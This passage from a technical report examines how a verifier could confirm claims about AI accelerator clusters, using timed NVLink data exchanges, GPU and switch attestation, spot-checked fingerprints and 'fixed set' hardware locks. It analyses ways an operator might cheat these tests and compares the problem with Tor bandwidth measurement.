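If every device has the seed, each can compute the other devices' data itself, and none has to send anything. Sheng and colleagues describe this danger in Proof of Backhaul. If corrupt challengers give the prover the secret keys behind their packets, the prover can generate part of the traffic itself and finish early. In a cluster, the prover can do this without corrupt challengers because it holds every seed from the start.

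An accelerator can easily recompute data faster than it could receive it. An A100 has 108 processors with 64 integer units each, which together perform almost 10 trillion operations a second at about 1.4 GHz. If a simple random-number generator needs ten operations for every four bytes, the chip can produce nearly 4 TB/s, over four times what a Blackwell Ultra GPU can receive over NVLink. A prover could therefore pass a test that used such a generator without having the links it claimed.

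Truly random data would prevent this, but the GPU cannot produce it quickly enough. The random-number source in SAGE yields 4 kB/s, so generating 90 GB would take 260 days. The verifier could send random data instead. Over the example line, filling the 20.7 TB of GPU memory in one Rubin rack would take 28 minutes. Filling the 12 PB that NVIDIA lists for a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs would take 11 days.

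A slow generator is more practical. Suppose the verifier gives each Rubin GPU its own seed and a generator that produces data from it at no more than 180 GB/s, a tenth of the one-way NVLink speed. At that rate, the GPU fills its 288 GB of memory in 1.6 seconds. The verifier waits until the memory is full before announcing which blocks each GPU must send to which others and starting the timer. The answer depends on each GPU's own data as well as what it receives, so the GPU must keep its own data and has no room for copies of the others'. If it recomputes their data instead, it can do so at no more than a tenth of the link speed.

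The prover might still hide copies in the memory of the ordinary processors. In a Rubin rack, each pair of GPUs shares a processor with 1.5 TB of memory, according to Wccftech. If the prover knew the partners in advance, it could store the right data there. The link from that processor to its GPUs is rated at 1.8 TB/s. If that counts both directions, one GPU could read the copy at 0.9 TB/s and appear to have half its NVLink bandwidth even if it had none.

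Announcing the partners late removes most of this advantage. The 1.5 TB has room for copies from about five of the other 70 GPUs, so if every GPU must receive equal amounts from all the others, the copies cover 7.4% of the data. Let *q* be the share that copies can cover, *g* the speed of recomputation and *b* the real bandwidth of the links. The remaining data arrives or comes into being at a combined rate of at most *b* + *g*, so

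*b* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *V*/*T* − *g*

If the test measures 1.8 TB/s, the verifier can be sure of at least 0.926 × 1.8 − 0.18 = 1.49 TB/s. That is 83% of the measured speed, higher than the 75% that Proof of Backhaul guarantees when a fifth of its challengers are corrupt.

This figure depends on the prover having no faster version of the generator, and choosing a generator with no hidden shortcuts is the hardest part of the design. Ivanov and colleagues wrote their checksum in the GPU's native machine code, and it ran about 230% faster than the version from NVIDIA's software tools. If the prover in the example had a similar speedup and could recompute at 594 GB/s instead of the 180 GB/s the verifier assumed, the guarantee would fall from 1.49 to 1.07 TB/s.

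### Checking the answer

The verifier must also be able to recognise a correct answer without owning a similar cluster. In SAGE, the verifier repeats the GPU's calculation on a CPU. A checksum that took the GPU half a second takes 21.6 seconds on one machine and 102 seconds on another. This delay does not affect the timing test, because the verifier stops timing when the answer arrives and can check it later.

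At a large site where each of 40,000 GPUs received 90 GB, checking everything would require the verifier to recreate 3.6 PB with a deliberately slow generator. Spot checks would reduce that work. Each GPU would compute a fingerprint of every block it received and, before the clock stopped, send one short hash committing it to all the fingerprints. The verifier would then pick 100 blocks at random and recreate only those. A GPU that had skipped a tenth of its blocks would escape detection with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

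The fingerprints must be quick to compute. If they take longer than the exchange, the test measures the processor instead of the links and understates an honest prover's bandwidth.

### Network delay and borrowed clusters

The time the verifier measures includes the time the challenge and the answer take to travel. Traudt and colleagues measured a round trip of 210 milliseconds between Bangalore and California. With that delay, the verifier can still distinguish 0.9 TB/s from 50 GB/s, since the times to move 90 GB differ by 1.7 seconds. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.8 TB/s is harder, because the times differ by only 12.5 milliseconds, and the delay on a busy internet route may vary by more than that.

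Subtracting the expected network delay from the measured time would be risky. Suppose a verifier exchanges 90 GB with a prover and subtracts 210 milliseconds for delay, but the prover has a computer near the verifier that can relay messages in 50 milliseconds. The prover gains 160 milliseconds, so links of 346 GB/s could appear to run at 900 GB/s. It is safer to subtract nothing, though an honest prover with 900 GB/s links would then get credit for only 290 GB/s. Exchanging more data reduces this error. With 9 TB sent in repeated rounds, the transfer takes 10 seconds and the credit rises to 881 GB/s.

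A longer test makes another kind of cheating easier. The challenge and the answer are short, so the prover can forward them to a better cluster somewhere else. A round trip to a site 1,000 km away takes about 10 milliseconds in optical fibre, a thousandth of a 10-second test. A good result therefore shows that the prover has access to some cluster with fast links, but not that it is the cluster in the claim.

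Ivanov and colleagues call this a proxy attack and prevent it by placing the verifier's program on the same machine as the GPU, where messages take about 500 nanoseconds. This allows a time limit so tight that a distant GPU would answer too late. The program runs in a protected area of an Intel processor, and an outside party checks it by attestation. The same arrangement could time an exchange between accelerators, but the verifier would have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys, as well as the clock.

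### Sustained speed and idle time

A 10-second test does not show that links can sustain their speed all day. Darir and colleagues criticised FlashFlow for the same weakness. This problem is probably smaller inside a rack, where the links are fixed hardware without a monthly data allowance. Between racks, many GPUs may share the same switches, so two of them can be fast while the others aren't sending data. All the devices in the claim would therefore have to exchange data at once during the test, as with Tor relays that share a machine. Testing at random times would make it harder to pass by speeding up the links only briefly, but the devices would still have to stop their ordinary work for each test.

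Most of the burden may come from that interruption. The test overwrites each GPU's memory, so the operator has to save the contents first and restore them afterwards. At an assumed 10 GB/s per GPU to storage, moving 288 GB takes 29 seconds each way. Filling the memory takes another 1.6 seconds and the exchange takes 10, so each test stops the cluster for about 70 seconds. If the operator can keep the contents in the ordinary processors' memory, the interruption falls to about 13 seconds.

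| Interruption per test | One test a day | One test an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | 0.02% of the time | 0.4% of the time |
| 70 seconds | 0.08% of the time | 1.9% of the time |

For a site with 40,000 GPUs, a 70-second interruption every day loses as much computing time as leaving 32 of them permanently idle. An hourly interruption would lose as much as idling 778. These estimates leave out the time a large training run needs to restart, which could exceed the test itself. Daily tests would be a small loss for most operators, but a customer or treaty partner would have to justify the noticeable loss from hourly tests.

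## Proving that accelerators form one cluster

A timed exchange sets a lower limit on the speed of a set of links, but a claim about a cluster is also a claim about the devices those links join. A prover who says it runs a cluster of *N* accelerators may be claiming up to four things:

- **Existence:** it has at least *N* distinct devices.
- **Connection:** those devices share one interconnect.
- **Identity:** they are the devices on an agreed list.
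- **Exclusion:** no other devices are attached to them.

This division is an inference from the ways a claim about a cluster can be false, not an established scheme. Different verifiers need different parts of it. A customer who rents 64 GPUs needs proof of existence and connection, but may not care which 64 they are. A government that licensed an export also needs proof of identity, to know that the buyer hasn't passed the chips on. A treaty that limits the size of clusters depends on exclusion.

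A speed test can support claims of existence and connection, because both are claims that the prover has at least a certain capability, and a fast result is hard to produce without it. It cannot support claims of identity or exclusion, because the response time does not reveal which chip computed the answer, and an extra device that stays idle during the test does not change that time.

Even when the test is used to prove that accelerators exist, it measures their capacity to move data rather than how many there are. A Rubin GPU's NVLink connections are twice as fast as a Blackwell Ultra GPU's, so 32 Rubin GPUs could move data as fast as 64 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. A customer might not mind, but a verifier that needs to count devices has to know which model it is testing.

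Whether a bandwidth test can show that accelerators form one cluster depends on which devices exchange data with each other. Suppose a prover has two groups of 32 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. NVLink connects the GPUs within each group, but only network cards, at 100 GB/s per GPU, connect the two groups. If each GPU sends 90 GB to a partner in its own group, the exchange takes 0.1 seconds and the two groups look like one cluster. If each GPU instead spreads its 90 GB evenly over the other 63, about 46 GB from each GPU has to cross between the groups, which takes 0.46 seconds. The verifier should therefore have every device exchange data with every other, or choose the partners at random.

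### Sixty-four keys on 32 devices

MirageFlow put many Tor relays on one machine, and a prover could try the same with accelerators. Suppose each device signs its answers with its own secret key, so that the verifier can tell the devices apart. The prover presents 64 keys but has only 32 devices, each answering for two keys. The verifier has a task that keeps a real device busy for one second. If it sends the task to one key at a time, every answer arrives after one second. If it happens to send the task to both keys of one device at once, that device needs two seconds to answer both.

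The verifier doesn't know which keys share a device, so it tests some at random. If it tests eight at once, the chance that all eight belong to different devices is

(64/64) × (62/63) × (60/62) × (58/61) × (56/60) × (54/59) × (52/58) × (50/57) ≈ 0.61

Each factor is the share of the remaining keys whose device has no task yet. The test therefore exposes a shared device about 39% of the time. Larger tests do much better, and repeated tests soon make up for a small size:

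| Keys tested at once | Exposed by one test | Exposed within ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 63% |
| 8 | 39% | 99% |
| 16 | 92% | almost 100% |

A smaller fraud takes longer to detect. If the prover has 60 devices and four of them answer for two keys each, a test of eight keys has about a 5.5% chance of exposing one of the four, and ten tests have a 43% chance. But the prover also gains much less, since it claims only four devices that it doesn't have.

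These chances assume that each key's work stays on one device. If the prover keeps all the keys in one program that passes each task to whichever device is idle, eight tasks go to eight devices and nothing looks wrong. The verifier can expose this prover only by testing more than 32 keys at once.

Testing 33 keys may not be enough in practice. If the program can also split tasks into small pieces, the 32 devices finish 33 tasks in only about 3% more time than 32 tasks. With all 64 keys, the work takes twice as long, which is hard to attribute to other causes. Exchanging data between every pair of keys takes 1.97 times as long, because each device has to send and receive for two keys and saves only the traffic between those two.

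Tor could not have filled thousands of relays with test traffic at once, but accelerators generate the test data themselves, so they can all be tested together. If all 64 accelerators are working on one training run, stopping eight of them usually stops the rest too, so testing all 64 disrupts the operator's work little more than testing eight.

### What GPUs and switches sign

The hardware determines whether a prover can move a key between devices. Manufacturers now build keys into their chips for attestation, which NVIDIA describes as cryptographic proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip).

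*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how a GPU produces this proof. NVIDIA fuses a key onto each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU loads only NVIDIA-signed firmware when it starts. A verifier sends the GPU a nonce (a single-use random number), and the GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and measurements (digital fingerprints) of the firmware. The nonce prevents the prover from sending an old report. The verifier compares the measurements with the correct values, which NVIDIA publishes.

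NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that its verification software can produce from a GPU's report. They include the model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match, and whether debugging functions are on. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists 23 similar items for the switches that connect the GPUs. Neither list includes link speed.

The latest version of both lists adds an optional item on connections. A GPU's report can include the switches it connects to, and a switch's report can include its GPUs. A verifier could use these to check connection and, in part, exclusion. In a server where each of eight GPUs connects to each of four switches, the GPUs' reports and the switches' reports should contain the same 32 GPU-switch pairs, and a ninth GPU would appear in the switches' reports. This use of the lists is an inference, and it would cover only NVLink.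 An operator could still attach more devices through the network cards.

NVIDIA has a tool that combines these reports for the multi-GPU mode of its Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the tool counts the GPUs and switches, checks that each is in the right mode, verifies the GPUs' reports and then the switches', and checks that the devices are connected in the expected arrangement. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the output for a server with eight GPUs and four switches is a table of five stages, each marked as a success.

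A customer who runs this tool on a virtual machine it controls can learn something from the table, but a distant verifier can't, because an operator could print the same table without testing anything. In the example, the tool also generates the nonces itself. A distant verifier would have to choose its own nonces and check the signed reports directly.

Newer documents describe signed reports for more of the equipment. For the switch trays in GB200 racks, NVIDIA lists the firmware of the switches and of three supporting components, the programs that start the switch's operating system, and some start-up settings. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* adds the NVLink 6 switch chip and several generations of network devices. Someone could now attest the devices along much of the path between two GPUs in different racks. But these reports establish what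 the devices are and what firmware they run, not what they're connected to.

The CPU matters as well. On Blackwell systems, the customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the owner of the computer cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the customer checks a report from the Intel processor and one from the GPU, which releases its encryption keys only after its own report passes. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both reports in one step, for one or several GPUs.

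### What the reports leave out

The largest gap is in verifying the switches' settings. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight B300 (Blackwell Ultra) GPUs. The server's owner runs a program called Fabric Manager, which controls which GPUs can reach each other through the switches and can divide the eight into groups of one, two, four or eight. A customer can verify the GPUs' reports and see which connections appear to be working, but cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the owner has configured it, or the routing tables that determine where the switches send data.

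These settings can change the speed by a factor of about 50,000. Two GPUs in a group of their own exchanged data at 510 GB/s. With NVLink disabled, the software fell back on an ordinary network connection, and the speed dropped to about 10 MB/s. These are single measurements, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The GPU's report doesn't include speed, so the verifier would need a timed exchange to learn which of the two speeds a customer was getting.

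Membership can also change quickly. Yin and Wang needed 10 to 20 seconds to set up or dissolve a group. An operator could join eight GPUs for a test and split them among four customers a minute later, or show an inspector four separate pairs and then join them. A proof that devices form one cluster holds only during the test. Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can be attested, which would at least record the grouping in a form the owner couldn't alter.

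The multi-GPU modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe are also limited to eight GPUs per virtual machine. A cluster of 64 GPUs would need at least eight virtual machines, each with its own reports, and the verifier would still have to show that the groups form one cluster. A timed exchange between the groups could show this. The verifier could not use the GPUs' performance counters instead, because NVIDIA turns them off in the full confidential mode to prevent information leaks.

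### Why a signed report is still a self-report

A device that signs a report is reporting on itself, as a Tor relay does when it publishes its observed bandwidth. Unlike the relay's operator, the device's operator should be unable to alter the program that produces the report. The report's reliability therefore depends on how well the firmware resists tampering and how well the key is kept secret.

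Both have failed on the processors that these systems depend on. SecurityWeek reported that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech had extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, an attacker could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protections and run AI workloads outside them. The attack requires physical access to the machine. A separate flaw allowed the operator of a server with certain AMD processors to forge reports using software alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about the flaw in August 2025 and published it the following April, and AMD issued updates.

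A verifier can respond to a software flaw by rejecting reports from old firmware, since the reports include version numbers. A stolen key is harder to deal with, because reports signed with it look genuine until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key.

Physical attacks are a bigger concern for a verifier checking a cluster than for an ordinary cloud customer. The customer mainly fears a dishonest employee or an intruder, and locked doors help against both. The verifier distrusts the building's owner, who can work on the chips for months. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's confidential mode is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

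A prover can also misuse a genuine report without breaking any chip. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who obtains a valid report from one machine and presents it as if it came from another. It proposes that the organisation that owns the machines should endorse them, which helps a customer who trusts the owner but fears an impostor, but does little when the owner is the prover. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* described a related problem with encrypted connections, in which a client checks a legitimate server but sends its data to a compromised one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

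For a cluster, the risk is that one device holds the key and another does the work. The prover in the earlier example might obtain 32 damaged GPUs that can still sign reports, and so present 64 genuine keys with only 32 working devices. Checking the answers would not reveal this. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that existing methods for checking a remote GPU's results do not establish which chip computed them. It proposes identifying a GPU from small differences in the timing of its memory, without any manufacturer's key. If this works against a dishonest owner, a form of timing test could help identify devices after all, but an owner who had studied one chip's timings might be able to imitate them on another.

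A better approach, though again an inference, is to extend SAGE, in which the verifier's program runs on the prover's machine. In a confidential virtual machine, the same program could check the GPUs' reports, time the exchange on those GPUs and sign the result. Yin and Wang's measurement of 510 GB/s shows that a program in such a virtual machine can time an exchange between GPUs. The prover would then have to defeat the hardware's protection to separate the keys from the work. The verifier would need permission to run its own program on the cluster. A customer already has that permission, but a foreign inspector would have to negotiate it.

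### Locking chips into a fixed set

None of these methods fully supports exclusion. A manufacturer could instead build chips that do not work with extra devices, rather than trying to detect those devices. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed such a design, called a "fixed set". Its chips could exchange data at high speed only within a predetermined group, to prevent a buyer from combining many small exported systems into one supercomputer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites their work as an example of growing interest in using chips to carry out AI policy.

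Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more general proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting each AI chip, or several chips together, in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules on what the chip does. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the key the chip uses to sign its claims, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. According to the 2025 overview, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could have the power to set the rules.

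A rule about cluster membership would need control over the chip's connections. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, include encrypted cluster formation and changes to the network controller among their options, and consider adding the hardware to existing accelerators as well as building it into new ones. In principle, encryption could exclude outsiders as follows:

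1. An authority signs a list of the devices that may form the cluster.
2. Each device's guarantee processor checks the list and agrees secret keys only with the other devices on it.
3. Each device encrypts everything it sends over the fast links and discards anything that it cannot decrypt with those keys.
4. A device that is not on the list can still be plugged in, but it can neither read the others' data nor send them any.

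Blackwell GPUs already encrypt NVLink traffic, so the idea can work on fast links. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s with encryption on, a little over half the link's rated one-way speed of 900 GB/s. They did not measure the same link without encryption, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall encryption caused.

A fixed set would do more for exclusion than any speed test, but it has limits. Each set needs an outside connection to send its results, and several sets could cooperate over those connections. Limiting the connections' speed in hardware would only slow that cooperation. The lock that fixes the set also depends on the same secret keys and tamper protection as attestation, and the owner would gain more by breaking it, because the result would be a larger cluster rather than just a false report.

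The list would also change constantly. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, a site with 40,000 would replace about 2,000, or five or six a day. Someone would have to confirm that each old chip was out of use and approve its replacement quickly enough to avoid idling the cluster. Otherwise, an operator could report working chips as broken and build a second cluster from them.

Manufacturers could start with simpler chips that show evidence of tampering. The think tank CNAS (2024), which proposed a hardened security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips, regarded this as a promising first step that might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Chips that fully resist tampering would come later and make visits less necessary.

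### How the setting differs from Tor

Tor has few ways to hold an operator to account. Anyone can run a relay without giving a name, and a new identity requires only a share of a network address. The directory authorities' main sanction is to remove the relay, but the operator can return the next day under a new identity. The verifier of an AI cluster usually knows who the prover is, and the prover has much more to lose than a relay operator does.

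Registered hardware would make false identities expensive. The ten-server attack on Tor needed about €7,000 worth of addresses for 1,090 relays. A single data-centre GPU usually costs several times that and comes with one key. A registry would also give the verifier a list to check against, but it would record who bought a chip, not where the chip is now, and it would not cover manufacturers outside the scheme.

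Penalties can make even a weak test useful. Suppose a customer pays $3 an hour for each of 64 GPUs, but the provider supplies only 32, each of which answers for two fixed keys. The fraud earns the provider $2,304 a day. If the customer tests eight random keys once a day, it will discover the fraud after about two and a half days on average. By then the provider will have gained about $5,900, so a contractual penalty above that amount would make the fraud unprofitable on average. In Tor, an attacker caught after the same amount of time pays no penalty and keeps whatever it has learned about users.

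Penalties work less well between governments. A state that secretly built a larger cluster might value it far more than any fine or trade restriction it expected to face, and other states might disagree about whether a suspicious result proved a violation.

Inspectors can trace cables, count devices and compare serial numbers with the registry, which no remote test can do. If 5% of the chips at a site are unregistered, an inspector who checks 100 at random has only a 0.6% chance of missing all of them. If one chip in a thousand is unregistered, that chance rises to 90%. Tor's authorities cannot visit thousands of relays in rented racks around the world, and if they tried, many operators would probably leave.

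The prover's wealth, however, makes cheating easier. An operator of 40,000 GPUs can afford a laboratory to extract keys, engineers to write a faster version of a test program, and custom hardware to imitate a slower or larger cluster. A method of breaking one chip may work on thousands of the same model, so the cost per chip can be small. Some Tor attackers also have a government's resources, but others, like those in the early experiments, needed only a slow home connection. The operator also owns every device, so unless the hardware is secure against its owner, the cluster has no equivalent of the honest relays that Tor's peer measurements relied on.

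A provider could also rent extra GPUs just for the test. If the provider in the example knew the hour of each day's test, it could rent 32 more GPUs for that hour at a cost of $96 and still keep most of its $2,304. The rented GPUs would have to be on the same fast interconnect to pass an exchange test, so this would be easiest for a large cloud company that can borrow them from another customer in the same building. A smaller provider would have to forward the whole test to a complete cluster elsewhere. Secret test times would make either method more expensive, because the extra GPUs would have to be available around the clock. Checking the registered keys in the same program would also expose the substitutes, provided the keys had stayed in their chips.

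A prover that wants to appear small can keep its extra devices out of the test. Tor's scanners never had to look for hidden relays, because a relay that clients cannot find gets no traffic. But hidden devices are the main danger to a limit on cluster size, and the verifier would have to look for them through sales records, power consumption and site visits.
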